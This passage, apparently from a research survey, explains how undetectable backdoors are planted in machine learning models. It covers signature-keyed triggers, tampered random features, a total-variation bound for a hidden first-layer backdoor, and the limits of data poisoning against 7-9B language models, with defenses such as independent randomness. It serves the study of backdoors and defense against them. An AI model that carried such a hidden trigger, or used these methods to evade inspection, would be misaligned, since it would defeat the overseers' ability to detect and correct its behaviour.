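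The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and hides the backdoor from a defender who can only query the model. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

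The second kind of construction hides the backdoor from a defender who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple types of model that compute random features of the input. The trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the features. The distance between the training data and clean data is therefore exactly zero, and detecting the tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

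Goldwasser and colleagues consider what a defender can do without detecting anything:

- The defender can demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. This costs much more than ordinary training and doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the algorithm.
- The defender can train the model a little further. They show that the signature backdoor can survive this.
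- The defender can add noise to each input and combine the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make bigger changes.

They doubt that data poisoning could achieve the same secrecy, because detectors that look for outlying representations have caught such attacks. That reason is weaker now that the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues evade detectors of this type. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better reason. If the model gets the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples, then training has learned that rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender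 to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples of triggers, so it doesn't help a defender who has no such examples and wants to know whether there is a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves against the secret.

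### Models that hide a backdoor from every test

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the total variation (TV) distance between honest and backdoored models. The bound holds with every weight visible, so it limits detection even by a defender with unlimited computing power.

In one type of backdoor, the trainer holds a secret vector z, and adding z to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Someone with z could therefore make two substantially different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

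The network's first layer must be a fixed matrix A of random Gaussian numbers that compresses n input values into m. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range. The trainer first picks z, with every entry 1 or −1, and then draws A at random from matrices for which Az is tiny.

This is hard to notice because an honest random matrix already has many such vectors. Let N(A) be the number of vectors that A nearly sends to zero. Planting one multiplies the probability density of A by N(A)/E N, where E N is the average of N over honest matrices. The TV between planted and honest matrices is therefore

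½·E|N(A)/E N − 1| ≤ ½·√(Var N)/E N,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Bogdanov and colleagues show that N varies little from one matrix to the next, so the TV is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. They also give an efficient test that gains an advantage of about this size over guessing, so the bound is nearly exact.

With n = 3,000 inputs and m = 30, √(m/n) is 0.1. The secret vector makes the first layer's output about 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than a typical vector of the same length does. Without the secret, the best known efficient algorithm shrinks the output by a factor of only about 10, ignoring constants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the secret can come close to the trainer's factor.

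The √(m/n) bound applies to an inspector who sees the model but doesn't know the trigger z, which the trainer draws afresh each time. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that an effective data-poisoning attack must make training sets distinguishable. That result assumed an inspector who knows the trigger, and anyone who knows z can confirm this backdoor by running the model on two inputs.

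The small total variation distance also limits what the trainer can change. On average, the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary data differs from an honest model's by at most about √(m/n), and the same bound holds for any other test chosen without knowledge of z. Because the trainer alters only the random numbers in the first layer, a client who generates that layer independently and checks that the trainer used it prevents this attack without having to detect it.
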